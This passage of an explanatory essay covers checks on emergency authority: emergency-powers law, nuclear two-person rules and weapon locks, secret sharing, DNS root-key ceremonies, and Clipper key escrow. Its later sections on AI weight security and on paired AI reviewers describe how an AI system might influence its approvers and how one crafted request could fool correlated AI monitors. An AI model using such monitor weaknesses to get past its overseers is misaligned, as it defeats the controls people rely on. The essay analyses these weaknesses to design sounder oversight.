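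A leader can also keep wide powers after an emergency formally ends. Turkey's government declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016 and used it to dismiss more than 140,000 people, according to Good Authority. The government let it end in 2018. By then, a new constitution had given President Erdoğan wide powers to rule by decree in ordinary times, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*. A reviewer who checked only whether the emergency had expired would have counted this as a success, even though Erdoğan no longer needed it.

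### What happens if nobody acts

A state of emergency can expire unless it is renewed, or it can continue until someone ends it. The choice matters because legislators are busy, divided and often afraid of looking weak in a crisis, so doing nothing is the easiest course. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that emergencies expire unless legislators renew them, with each renewal harder to obtain than the last.

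Under his plan, the executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Early in a crisis, when speed matters most and almost everyone agrees, approval would be easy. A government that still wanted the powers after six months would need much of the opposition to agree. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60%.

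| Rule | If nobody acts | Who can end it against the holder's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 48 | The decree continues | A majority of the Reichstag, which the president can dissolve |
| National Emergencies Act, 1976 version | It ends after a year, but the president can renew it alone | A majority of both chambers |
| National Emergencies Act since 1985 | The same | Two-thirds of both chambers |
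| Ackerman's plan after six months | It ends within two months | Just over a fifth of the legislature, by refusing to renew it |

The American rule has an end date, but in practice it works more like Article 48 because the president can renew the emergency. An expiry date restrains the holder of emergency powers only if someone else decides whether to extend them.

Under Ackerman's plan, just over a fifth of the legislature could end powers that everyone else thinks necessary in a real and lasting emergency, or demand unrelated favours for renewing them. A government facing that risk might instead write the powers into ordinary law, with no end date. For emergencies that threaten lives for years, a fixed requirement of 60% may be a better compromise.

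High thresholds also fail when one party wins nearly every seat. El Salvador's president declared an emergency over gang violence in March 2022, and it has been extended repeatedly since, according to The Recursive. His party won 54 of the 60 seats in the legislature in 2024, or 90%, enough to extend the emergency even under Ackerman's last threshold. Thresholds should also be based on all elected members rather than votes cast, so that a government can't meet them by arresting deputies. The Enabling Act won 83% of the votes cast in 1933, which would have satisfied an 80% rule, but only 69% of the 647 elected deputies.

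### Keeping the holder away from the people who can say no

In most of these cases, the person with emergency power also had some power over the body that could take it away. Hindenburg could dissolve the Reichstag, and Hitler could arrest its members. An American president can veto a resolution to end an emergency he declared. Whoever holds emergency power must therefore not control the body that can end it. Control includes deciding whether that body exists, who sits in it, when it meets and whether its vote takes effect.

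The executive may still need to declare the emergency, since a parliament can take days to assemble. That is tolerable if the first grant of emergency powers is short and someone else must approve the next one.

Later constitutions closed the gap that Brüning had used. Under West Germany's 1968 emergency rules, the Bundestag, the successor to the Reichstag, can end a state of defence at any time, and nobody may dissolve it during one. France's president likewise cannot dissolve the National Assembly while using his exceptional powers.

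President Yoon Suk-yeol's declaration of martial law on 3 December 2024 tested such a rule in South Korea. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it, and gives him no power to dissolve the Assembly. Yoon ordered the military to seize the building instead. The Israel Democracy Institute credits mass protests, parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces with stopping him. Of the Assembly's 300 members, 190 got in, and all voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it and later lost his office.

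The vote needed 151 members, so soldiers could have prevented it by keeping out another 40. The constitutional rule made Yoon's attempt unlawful and gave everyone a clear vote to support, but it still depended on people with weapons choosing not to use them.

In a computer system, the emergency account should not be able to extend its own time limit, remove its reviewers or disable the accounts of people who can shut it off. Software can enforce an end date without anyone's cooperation, as long as the account cannot change the clock. Influence over the approvers is harder to block, particularly if the AI system requesting emergency access also supplies the evidence for it.

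## Requiring two people to act: nuclear weapons

Yoon's attempt at martial law failed partly because some soldiers hesitated. With nuclear weapons, the US Air Force tries not to depend on any one person's conscience. It requires at least two people for any task on a weapon or its most sensitive controls, and each must be able to recognize and stop a wrong act by the other.

### The two-person rule in practice

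A second person adds little protection unless they understand what the first is doing. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) therefore requires each member of a two-person team to be able to promptly detect a mistake or an unauthorized step in the task. Members also need safety training, a certificate of personal reliability and an assignment to that task. Two people with only interim certificates cannot form a team, and a guard controlling the entrance cannot count as the second person for somebody inside.

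The Air Force calls the areas where this rule applies no-lone zones. It locks up sensitive parts in storage with two padlocks or a lock with two combinations, and nobody may be able to unlock them alone. Unqualified visitors need an escort of two qualified people. Staff must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened. This makes the rule easier to enforce than a ban on tampering, because nobody has to prove what the person did or intended.

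The stated aim of the two-person rule has become more modest. The 2013 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* described the rule as ensuring that a lone individual cannot do something wrong, while the 2020 edition describes it as minimizing and detecting opportunities for wrongdoing. The newer wording is more accurate because the rule cannot stop two people who conspire.

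### Launching a Minuteman missile

The United States keeps its Minuteman III missiles in underground silos and controls them from separate underground launch centres, each staffed by two officers. The launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to confirm that a launch order is authentic before they send any command to the missiles.

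One officer may sleep during a shift, but both must be awake when the container that holds the authentication codes is unlocked or when almost anyone else is in the room. Their squadron commander may visit while one officer sleeps, unless he has had access to the Air Force's studies of unauthorized launches.

Two officers might still conspire, or an intruder might overpower both, so other launch centres act as a further check. At least two centres must be able to monitor each silo and cancel a launch command sent to it. A timer delays a launch command sent by only one centre for at least 30 minutes, which gives other crews time to notice and cancel it. If nobody does, the command can then take effect, so one surviving crew could still carry out an order during a war. Commands from two centres take effect without the delay.

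This arrangement makes it easier to stop a launch than to start one, and the Air Force keeps it that way when equipment fails. If only one centre can still monitor missiles and cancel a launch, its crew normally erases its launch codes but keeps the code for cancelling. At high readiness, the crew may keep its launch codes, but the Air Force then adds a second crew as soon as it can, and both crews must authenticate an order. If a centre could launch a missile that no other centre can monitor and stop, personnel lock the silo's safety switch by hand.

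The Air Force's safety rules also let commanders depart from most of the rules in an emergency if they report it afterwards. But even in an emergency, commanders may not use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order, or hand one to another country's forces without an order permitting the transfer.

### Locks for weapons on allied aircraft

The two-person rule is hard to apply where most of the people around a weapon serve another country. By 1960, the United States had placed nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe that were ready to take off. In West Germany, a soldier who was advised to shoot at the bombs was the only visible sign of American control over a loaded aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit.

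President Kennedy wondered whether control of the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to allies until there were plans to fit permissive action links, or PALs. A PAL is a coded lock built into the weapon that keeps anyone without the code from arming it.

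The computer scientist Steven Bellovin pieced together much of the locks' history from published and declassified records. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), he identifies distrust of allies as the original motive. France seemed politically unstable, Greece and Turkey were hostile to each other, and the Soviet Union greatly feared German access to nuclear weapons.

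On 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which set out four possible aims in order of technical difficulty:

1. Stop one mentally disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for US control.
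3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seizes it.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards at least partly met the first aim. The fourth would need further research, because a thief with enough time might bypass the lock unless the attempt made the weapon destroy itself. He still recommended the available locks as good enough for a crash program.

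He also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, Washington could release it to the American custodian in the field. The weapons could then be used as quickly as if they had no locks, but control over them would be just as weak.

### Inside the lock

The earliest PALs had three-digit combinations, and some later ones had four digits so that two people could each know half. Each person would then have only 100 possibilities left to try, so splitting such a short code offers little protection if the lock allows unlimited guesses. Later locks took codes of six or twelve digits, and too many wrong entries disabled the weapon until a weapons plant rebuilt it.

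The position of the lock matters as much as the code. In 1961 Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos scientist who had advised the soldier to shoot at the bombs, described a two-part prototype. A user would enter the code at an accessible connector, while the part that checked it sat deep inside the weapon and interrupted the arming circuits. Bypassing the lock would mean taking the weapon apart and reassembling it. Designers later added a protective skin that disables the weapon if someone tries to cut through it.

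The internal mechanism of PALs remains classified, and Bellovin wrote that after all his research he still knew nothing definite about how they work. He suspected that the lock switches off the high-voltage path to the detonators, at first with rotors like those in wartime cipher machines and later with a microprocessor. He also considered whether the code might decrypt the timing of the explosion, but found no published evidence for this.

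Early models were difficult but possible to bypass, and some carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Bellovin thought nobody could bypass the newest type. His judgment depends on what people with access to the designs have chosen to publish, and outsiders cannot test it.

He also concluded that computer security systems should block use at the one point every use has to pass through. A company fails to do this if it puts strong checks on its administration website but leaves the same powers open through command-line tools.

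### Military resistance and slow installation

Many in the US military opposed PALs. They resented the implication that the country could not trust its own forces, and they feared that a faulty lock or missing code would make a weapon fail in wartime. According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks because they could then place short-range weapons near the front line. Soviet troops who overran a position might have been able to use any unlocked weapons they captured.

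Wiesner's memo estimated that the program Kennedy chose would be complete by August 1964, but in 1974 some US nuclear weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PALs. In 1981 about half the locks were still mechanical combination locks, the kind Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap.

The Navy's submarine missiles had no permissive action links (PALs), because an enemy was unlikely to capture the missiles and messages could be slow to reach a submerged vessel. The Navy relied instead on several keys and a procedure involving most of the crew. By 1997, it had added a coded control on launching.

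The U.S. Department of Defense's August 1963 memo *Permissive link for Minuteman* postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report. The missiles eventually received a launch lock, but whether it restrained anyone before 1977 is disputed.

### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a nuclear security researcher, served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had set the locks to 00000000 and that every crew knew it. As part of the launch checklist, officers had to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in another digit. Robert McNamara, who was defense secretary in the 1960s and believed he had secured the missiles with these locks, was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told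 him.

The Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). It did so in a document prepared for Congress, which had asked about the claim after press reports.

Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition showed a panel with eight code switches, which crews were to keep at 00000000 under normal conditions. Its launch checklist had no step for entering another code. The 1978 edition added a step requiring the crew to enter an unlock code before enabling the missiles.

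According to the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, and it planned to let one officer sleep on duty to make the heavier schedule bearable. Because it could no longer rely on two awake officers watching each other, it removed the enabling code from the launch centres and had it sent with the launch order instead.

This evidence strongly supports Blair's main point that, before 1977, a crew already had everything it needed to enable its missiles. It is less clear whether the zeros were a "code", because the manual gives the switch positions but does not establish what the missile would have done with different digits. Crawford, in *nuclear safety*, suggests that the zeros date from a period when the equipment was in place but the locking system was not yet officially in service. If so, the Air Force could deny ever using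 such a code, and Blair could still be accurately describing what he saw on the panel.

Many retellings call the zeros the code for a PAL, which is probably wrong. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that a PAL is inside the weapon, while Blair's panel controlled the missile's launch. Someone who removed the warhead would bypass the launch control but still have to defeat any lock inside the warhead.

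Bellovin adds that PALs were meant to deal with physical capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers. That fits Minuteman, which Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover, but it is too broad for PALs in general, since Wiesner's third aim expressly included unauthorized use by American forces.

The Strategic Air Command could leave its lock open because it controlled the setting. It also had a reason to, since according to Blair it worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. A lock restrains people only while it is set, so the people it restrains should not control the setting. Someone outside the group also needs to check regularly that the people on duty cannot open the lock with what they already know. McNamara ordered the locks in the 1960s but apparently did not learn that they had not worked as he intended until Blair told him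 in 2004.

### One person gives the order

The two-person rule applies to the people who carry out a launch order, but the president can give that order alone. US law and practice do not require the agreement of Congress, the defense secretary or any general. The president identifies himself with codes on a small card. Jimmy Carter's card once went to the cleaners with his clothes, according to Bellovin, and the FBI accidentally took Ronald Reagan's after a gunman shot him in 1981.

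Those codes help to establish who is giving the order, but not whether he is sober, well informed or right. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, training as a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know this, took him off the course and later discharged him.

In safety design, the U.S. Air Force treats targeting data as valid once it arrives through the national command channels. The weapon system must then protect the data from tampering, but it isn't designed to check the choice of target.

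Adding people further down the chain of command would not change this. Ten officers who each confirm that an order is authentic would make a forgery harder, but all ten would pass on a genuine order given in error. Requiring two people to carry out an order therefore does not check whether the order should have been given. For that, the second person needs the authority to refuse an order on its merits and enough information to judge them.

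The Soviet Union paid more attention to who the second person worked for. According to Bellovin, it used three parties: the military, the KGB security service and a political officer. When the United States offered it lock technology in 1971, it declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people." Officers from separate organizations are less likely to conspire than two members of one crew. But all three answered to the same leadership, so the arrangement protected no better against a bad order from the top.

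### Authority given in advance

The president's control could also fail if an enemy killed him before he could give an order. According to Blair (2014), the writer Eric Schlosser obtained several declassified studies of this danger, all of which concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Schlosser also obtained documents setting out the conditions under which successive presidents had authorized senior commanders to launch without them.

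Eisenhower had approved the first advance delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons in 1957. His successors kept it while they tightened control in other ways. On 2 July 1962, less than four weeks after ordering PALs, Kennedy received a secret memo from General Maxwell Taylor on delegating this authority, according to a State Department list of documents.

Advance delegation conflicts with the use of coded locks. Feaver and Geers noted that such delegation cannot work if commanders need a code from Washington. But if many commanders hold the codes, the locks do less to keep control in civilian hands. The Air Force kept encrypted PAL codes at its bases, so the codes were close at hand but could not be read without a further message. Someone must still be able to send that message after the president is dead.

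Advance instructions can also contain mistakes that nobody notices until much later. Until October 1968, American instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the country. This applied even if only one of them had attacked or the attack was accidental. President Johnson then approved changes that allowed a more limited response. People who delegate emergency authority to an AI system in advance would face the same difficulty in writing its instructions.

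### Whether the president should need a second vote

The argument for a second vote is that the president is the only person in the chain whose error or illness nobody else can formally correct. Officials have sometimes tried to provide a check informally. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House, though he had no clear legal authority to do so. Such improvised checks also weaken the principle that elected leaders control the military.

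The main objection to requiring a second vote is that there may not be time for it. A missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. The president might have only minutes to decide, and the second voter might be out of contact or already dead. An enemy could also see that person as a target.

Choosing the second voter is also difficult. A defense secretary is easy to reach and well informed, but the president appoints and can dismiss him, much as Weimar presidents could dismiss the chancellors who countersigned their decrees. Congressional leaders are more independent, but they may know less about the situation and be harder to reach in time. Some opponents argue that Congress cannot constitutionally give anyone a veto over the commander in chief.

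Several proposals avoid the problem of speed by covering only first use, when no nuclear attack on the United States is under way. Since 2016, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey have repeatedly introduced a bill to prohibit a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized the strike. In 2017, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a quicker check, in which the defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

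A check limited to first use has a serious gap because it exempts a president who mistakenly believes that missiles are already on their way. In November 1979, a training scenario on a US warning computer looked like a massive Soviet attack until officers checked the radars and satellites and found no sign of one. A second vote would be valuable in such a case, but there would be very little time to hold it.

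The argument for a second vote seems stronger for a first strike. The president would usually have hours or days to consider it, so waiting for another person would do little harm, while a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war. The question is harder when intelligence suggests that an enemy is about to attack, because the president may then see a first strike as self-defence and any delay as dangerous.

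Congress has adopted none of these proposals, and US policy still leaves the decision to the president alone. How much authority presidents now delegate in advance is secret. Military officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, which provides a limited check. At a Senate hearing in November 2017, General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, said he would have declined to proceed if he had doubts about an order's legality. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

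## Dividing a key among several holders

Someone who knows half of a short PAL code can easily guess the other half. A better method divides the key so that one part gives no help in guessing the rest. It also allows for spare holders. For example, any two of three people can recover the key when the third is ill or out of reach. Requiring any k of n named holders to act together is called k-of-n approval.

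### Shamir's secret sharing

Ordinary locks are poorly suited to such rules. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir instead treats the secret as a number and hides it in the equation of a line or curve.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, here 3, and writes the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each holder gets one point on the line:

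- f(1) = 10, so the first share is (1, 10).
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2, so the second share is (2, 2).
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5, so the third share is (3, 5).

Two points determine a line. Between the first two shares, the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Subtracting the slope from the value at x = 1 gives the value at x = 0, which is the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Either of the other pairs of shares gives the same result.

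A holder who has only (1, 10) learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 4, the slope would be 6. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one line through that point, and because the slope was chosen at random, all eleven are equally likely, no matter how much computing power the holder has. Real schemes use a prime far larger than 11, since anyone could guess a secret with only eleven possible values. To require three holders instead of two, the designer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and so on for higher thresholds.

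The designer can add a holder without changing anyone else's share, or give senior people more shares. In Shamir's example, a company requires three shares to sign a cheque and gives its president three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. In a two-share scheme, the designer can also draw a new line through the same secret and hand out new shares. A thief who steals one share this year and another next year then has points on different lines, which together don't reveal the key. Replacing the key itself is a safer way to revoke a former holder's access. New shares do so only if too few people kept their old ones, because enough old shares from one set will still recover the key.

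### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir's cheque-signing device reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the company's secret key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The whole key is briefly in one machine. If someone has tampered with that machine, it could keep a copy during a single approved use, and that person could then sign permanently.

Threshold signatures let the holders of a divided key sign without ever rebuilding it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. In a threshold scheme, each holder uses their own share to compute part of the signature, and software combines the parts.

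The small example shows how this is possible. The secret is twice the first share minus the second: 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. If signing the message "4" means multiplying it by the secret, the signature is 28, or 6 modulo 11. The first holder computes 4 × 2 × 10 = 80, or 3 modulo 11. The second computes −4 × 2 = −8, which is also 3 modulo 11. They add their results to get 6 without showing each other their shares. This version is insecure, because anyone could divide 6 by 4 modulo 11 and find the secret. Real schemes do a similar sum inside a mathematical function that nobody knows how to reverse in a practical amount of time. Holders can also generate their shares jointly, so that nobody has the whole key even at the start.

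With a threshold signature, the holders approve one message at a time and never hand over the key, but they still need to know what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The thieves had tampered with the software that showed the signers each transfer, so the signers all approved a different transfer from the routine payment on their screens.

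### Choosing k and n

Suppose each holder answers an urgent request in time 90% of the time and wrongly approves a bad one 5% of the time. These invented figures show how the threshold affects both kinds of failure. The last column adds a 2% chance that a single cause, such as tampered software, misleads all the holders at once.

| Rule | Enough holders answer | Wrongful approval if errors are independent | Wrongful approval with a shared cause |
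|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 90% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Two of two | 81% | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.725% | 2.7% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.12% | 2.1% |

If any two of three holders can approve a request, the chance that enough of them answer is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The chance of wrongful approval, if all three review the request, is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. Adding a third holder solves most of the availability problem that the second creates. It nearly triples the rate of wrongful approval, because a dishonest requester has three pairs to try, but the rate stays below 1%. Designers can reduce that risk by showing each holder's refusal to the others.

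With the shared cause included, the rate under two of two becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 2.2%, and the shared cause accounts for almost nine-tenths of it. Going from two of three to three of five lowers the rate only from 2.7% to 2.1%. Halving the chance of the shared cause under two of three would lower it to 1.7%.

Before adding more holders, it usually helps to find out what the existing ones have in common. They may have the same employer, read the same report or use the same software. In the 1990s, the US government planned to split the keys of its Clipper encryption chip between two agencies, but both belonged to the executive branch.

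### The key to the internet's root zone

The internet's Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the answers, and the chain of signatures starts with one key for the root zone, the top level of the system. The nonprofit ICANN manages this key through IANA, its technical arm.

The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate a device and to stay for as long as it is active. The officers come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, which manages the root zone's everyday signing key. Each has a physical key to a safe deposit box at the site. The policy also publishes the PIN for every officer's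 smartcard, 11223344. Like the Minuteman zeros, the PIN keeps nobody out, but IANA openly relies on locking up the cards and having people watch instead.

Seven other outsiders hold shares of a key that decrypts the backups. Any five of them can rebuild it, but they would still need a backup from one of the secure sites. If each holder were reachable with probability 0.9, at least three of seven would be available 99.98% of the time, and at least five 97.4% of the time. A threshold of three therefore suits the regular signings, while five suits a recovery that may never be necessary. Losing three shares would make the backup key unrecoverable, so IANA asks every holder to prove each year that they still have theirs.

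The officers normally meet every three months for a signing ceremony. According to an account quoted by Schneier (2020) in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*, everyone present checks each step, the event is livestreamed, and at the end the participants seal the parts and return them to separate safes. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so a thief could use a stolen one only briefly, but the system depends on the officers turning up for the next ceremony.

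On 11 February 2020, the day before Root KSK Ceremony 40, staff found that one of the safes would not open. The officers had already travelled to California. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a locksmith had to drill through the safe, the method its manufacturer recommends, and the job took two days instead of a few hours. The ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February. Davies told participants in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that IANA had a complete second site in Virginia to fall back on. Without that site, one jammed lock could have stopped the scheme from working, even though it was designed to work with four of the seven officers absent.

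Two months later, the pandemic kept nearly all the officers at home. Four of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who acted as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three, The Register (2020) reported, because nobody knew when the officers could travel again. The ceremony thus granted more than usual, with fewer independent people present. The officers had agreed to this, but the staff held both their own keys and those of the people meant to check them.

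IANA can also sign without the officers' agreement. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes and sign if the officers are unavailable and signatures are about to expire, provided that staff film the event. The officers can therefore make secret misuse very hard, but they cannot block a signing that staff are determined to carry out in public. This is sensible for the root zone, where lapsed signatures would stop names from working across much of the internet, but it would be a poor choice for a permission that is more dangerous to use than to withhold.

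If both sites were lost, staff could create a temporary key elsewhere, but operators around the world would have to set their computers to trust it. Computers that update automatically accept a new key only after it has appeared for 30 days, signed by the current key. The operators are in effect holders too, because no one at ICANN can act for them.

This is also why replacing the key takes so long. IANA generated the latest root key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and started signing with it on 11 October 2026. It had planned to replace the key every three years, but the previous one had signed for eight, a delay ICANN blames on the pandemic and a change of hardware. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports ICANN's announcement that the change was completed as planned and that it was investigating reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der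 Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* cites one administrator who reported that older servers could no longer look up signed names and that email was no longer getting through.

The old key no longer signs, but IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules its revocation for 11 January 2027, three months after the change. Until then, a thief with a copy could still forge signatures that many computers would accept.

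### Two-party authorization for AI model weights

AI developers use a simpler form of shared control to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Someone who copies the weights can run the system without the developer's restrictions, and the developer cannot revoke the copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND described 38 ways to steal the weights and recommended keeping them on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

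OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that access to storage containing model weights requires approval from more than one party and expires after a set time. Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, this limit gives staff time to notice a theft even if both approvers were fooled.

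The companies wrote these descriptions themselves and did not report how many requests approvers refused. Two-party authorization also covers only access that someone requests. The servers that run a model constantly read its weights, so a person who can change the servers' software without a second person's approval may be able to reach the weights without requesting access. Changes to that software must also require two-party authorization.

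### Whether two AI reviewers count as two parties

A developer could have one AI system check another's requests and add a second reviewer to catch the first reviewer's mistakes. Two copies of the same model are close to being a single party, since an input that fools one will probably fool the other. Different companies often train their models on similar data, so those models may be less independent than they seem.

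*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors grew more alike as models improved, and that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these results may understate how similar current models' errors are.

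The 60% figure cannot be used directly in the k-of-n calculation because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. An approval rule depends on how often the second reviewer is wrong when the first one is. A developer can measure this by giving both reviewers the same 1,000 known-bad requests. If each wrongly approves 50 and their errors are independent, both will approve the same request about 2.5 times. If they both approve 25 of the same requests, the second reviewer has only halved the number of wrong approvals, instead of cutting it to a twentieth.

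Testing with random requests still won't show whether an attacker could write one request that fools both models. Giving the reviewers different evidence would make such an attack harder. For example, one could read the request while the other checks the network logs without seeing the requester's explanation. A human approver adds a different kind of judgment, but only if they look at more than the two models' summaries. The reviewers also need different administrators, because someone who can change both models' instructions can supply both approvals.

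## Storing a key for government access: from the Clipper chip to Apple's dispute with Britain

The organizations in these examples divided a key to protect something of their own. In key escrow, third parties store a copy of someone else's decryption key, or parts of it, for later authorized use. Governments have sought key escrow since the early 1990s as a form of exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read data that encryption would otherwise keep from them. The authorities would use the key only in particular investigations, but someone would have to keep it secure and available all the time.

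### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). The government announced the chip in April 1993, and AT&T recalled its first model and sold one containing the chip instead.

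An encrypted call between two Clipper telephones worked like this:

1. The telephones agree on a session key, a fresh 80-bit number that encrypts only that call.
2. Each chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own permanent unit key. Two government agencies each hold one part of that unit key.
3. The chip adds its serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short number computed from other data so that the receiver can detect errors. It then encrypts the whole package with a "family key" common to all the chips. The 128-bit result is the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.
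4. The chip sends the LEAF ahead of the conversation. The receiving chip checks it and refuses to decrypt the call if the check fails.
5. Agents with authority for a wiretap record the call and the LEAF. They open the LEAF with the family key, read the serial number and give it to the two agencies, which each return their part of the unit key. The agents combine the parts, decrypt the session key and use it to decrypt the call.

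Because the unit key is permanent, the last step lets the agents decrypt every call the chip has made or will make, as long as someone recorded the call. The agencies could refuse the next request, but they could not take back a key they had already released, so the wiretap would end on time only if the agents deleted the key.

### The 16-bit checksum

Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know what forced users to send a genuine LEAF. The NSA gave him a computer card containing a related chip and agreed to let him publish his findings. He discovered that the card rejected a LEAF if he changed a single bit or reused one from an earlier session. But the receiving chip did not have the sending chip's unit key, so it could verify only the checksum, not whether the LEAF really contained the session key.

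A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has one chance in 65,536 of passing. A user could have his own chip test random strings until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real LEAF. The other telephone would accept the call, and both users would have the chip's strong encryption. Agents who opened the fake LEAF would find a meaningless number instead of the session key.

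In his 1994 paper, Blaze estimated that the search would take about 42 minutes on average with his card. That is a long delay for a phone call but matters less for an email. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the search to about five years (42 minutes × 65,536). Unlike a permissive action link, the chip did not limit the number of wrong guesses.

A longer checksum would have fixed this flaw, but it would not have made the scheme much better at catching criminals. Two people who wanted to avoid wiretaps could still have encrypted their messages with other software first, so agents who decrypted the outer layer would have found another underneath.

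### Why the programme failed

Export rules gave companies a strong reason to adopt Clipper. US law treated encryption products as munitions and required a licence to export them, but companies could freely export products containing Clipper. Even so, only AT&T made a full product with the chip, and its device cost more than $1,000. The government had promised to buy a significant number in return for AT&T's cooperation.

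Other manufacturers had little reason to follow. Clipper required special hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software. The NSA kept the cipher secret, so outside experts could not check it. Customers also had to trust the government to guard the stored keys, and the scheme relied on criminals choosing a product that the government had publicly said it could decrypt.

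Blaze's finding was embarrassing for the Clipper programme, but the lack of buyers probably did more harm. Officials then proposed having private companies hold the keys. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) reports that governments abandoned that effort in 2000 under pressure from industry and political resistance from the European Union, among others. The United States relaxed its export controls around the same time.

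### The technical case against stored keys

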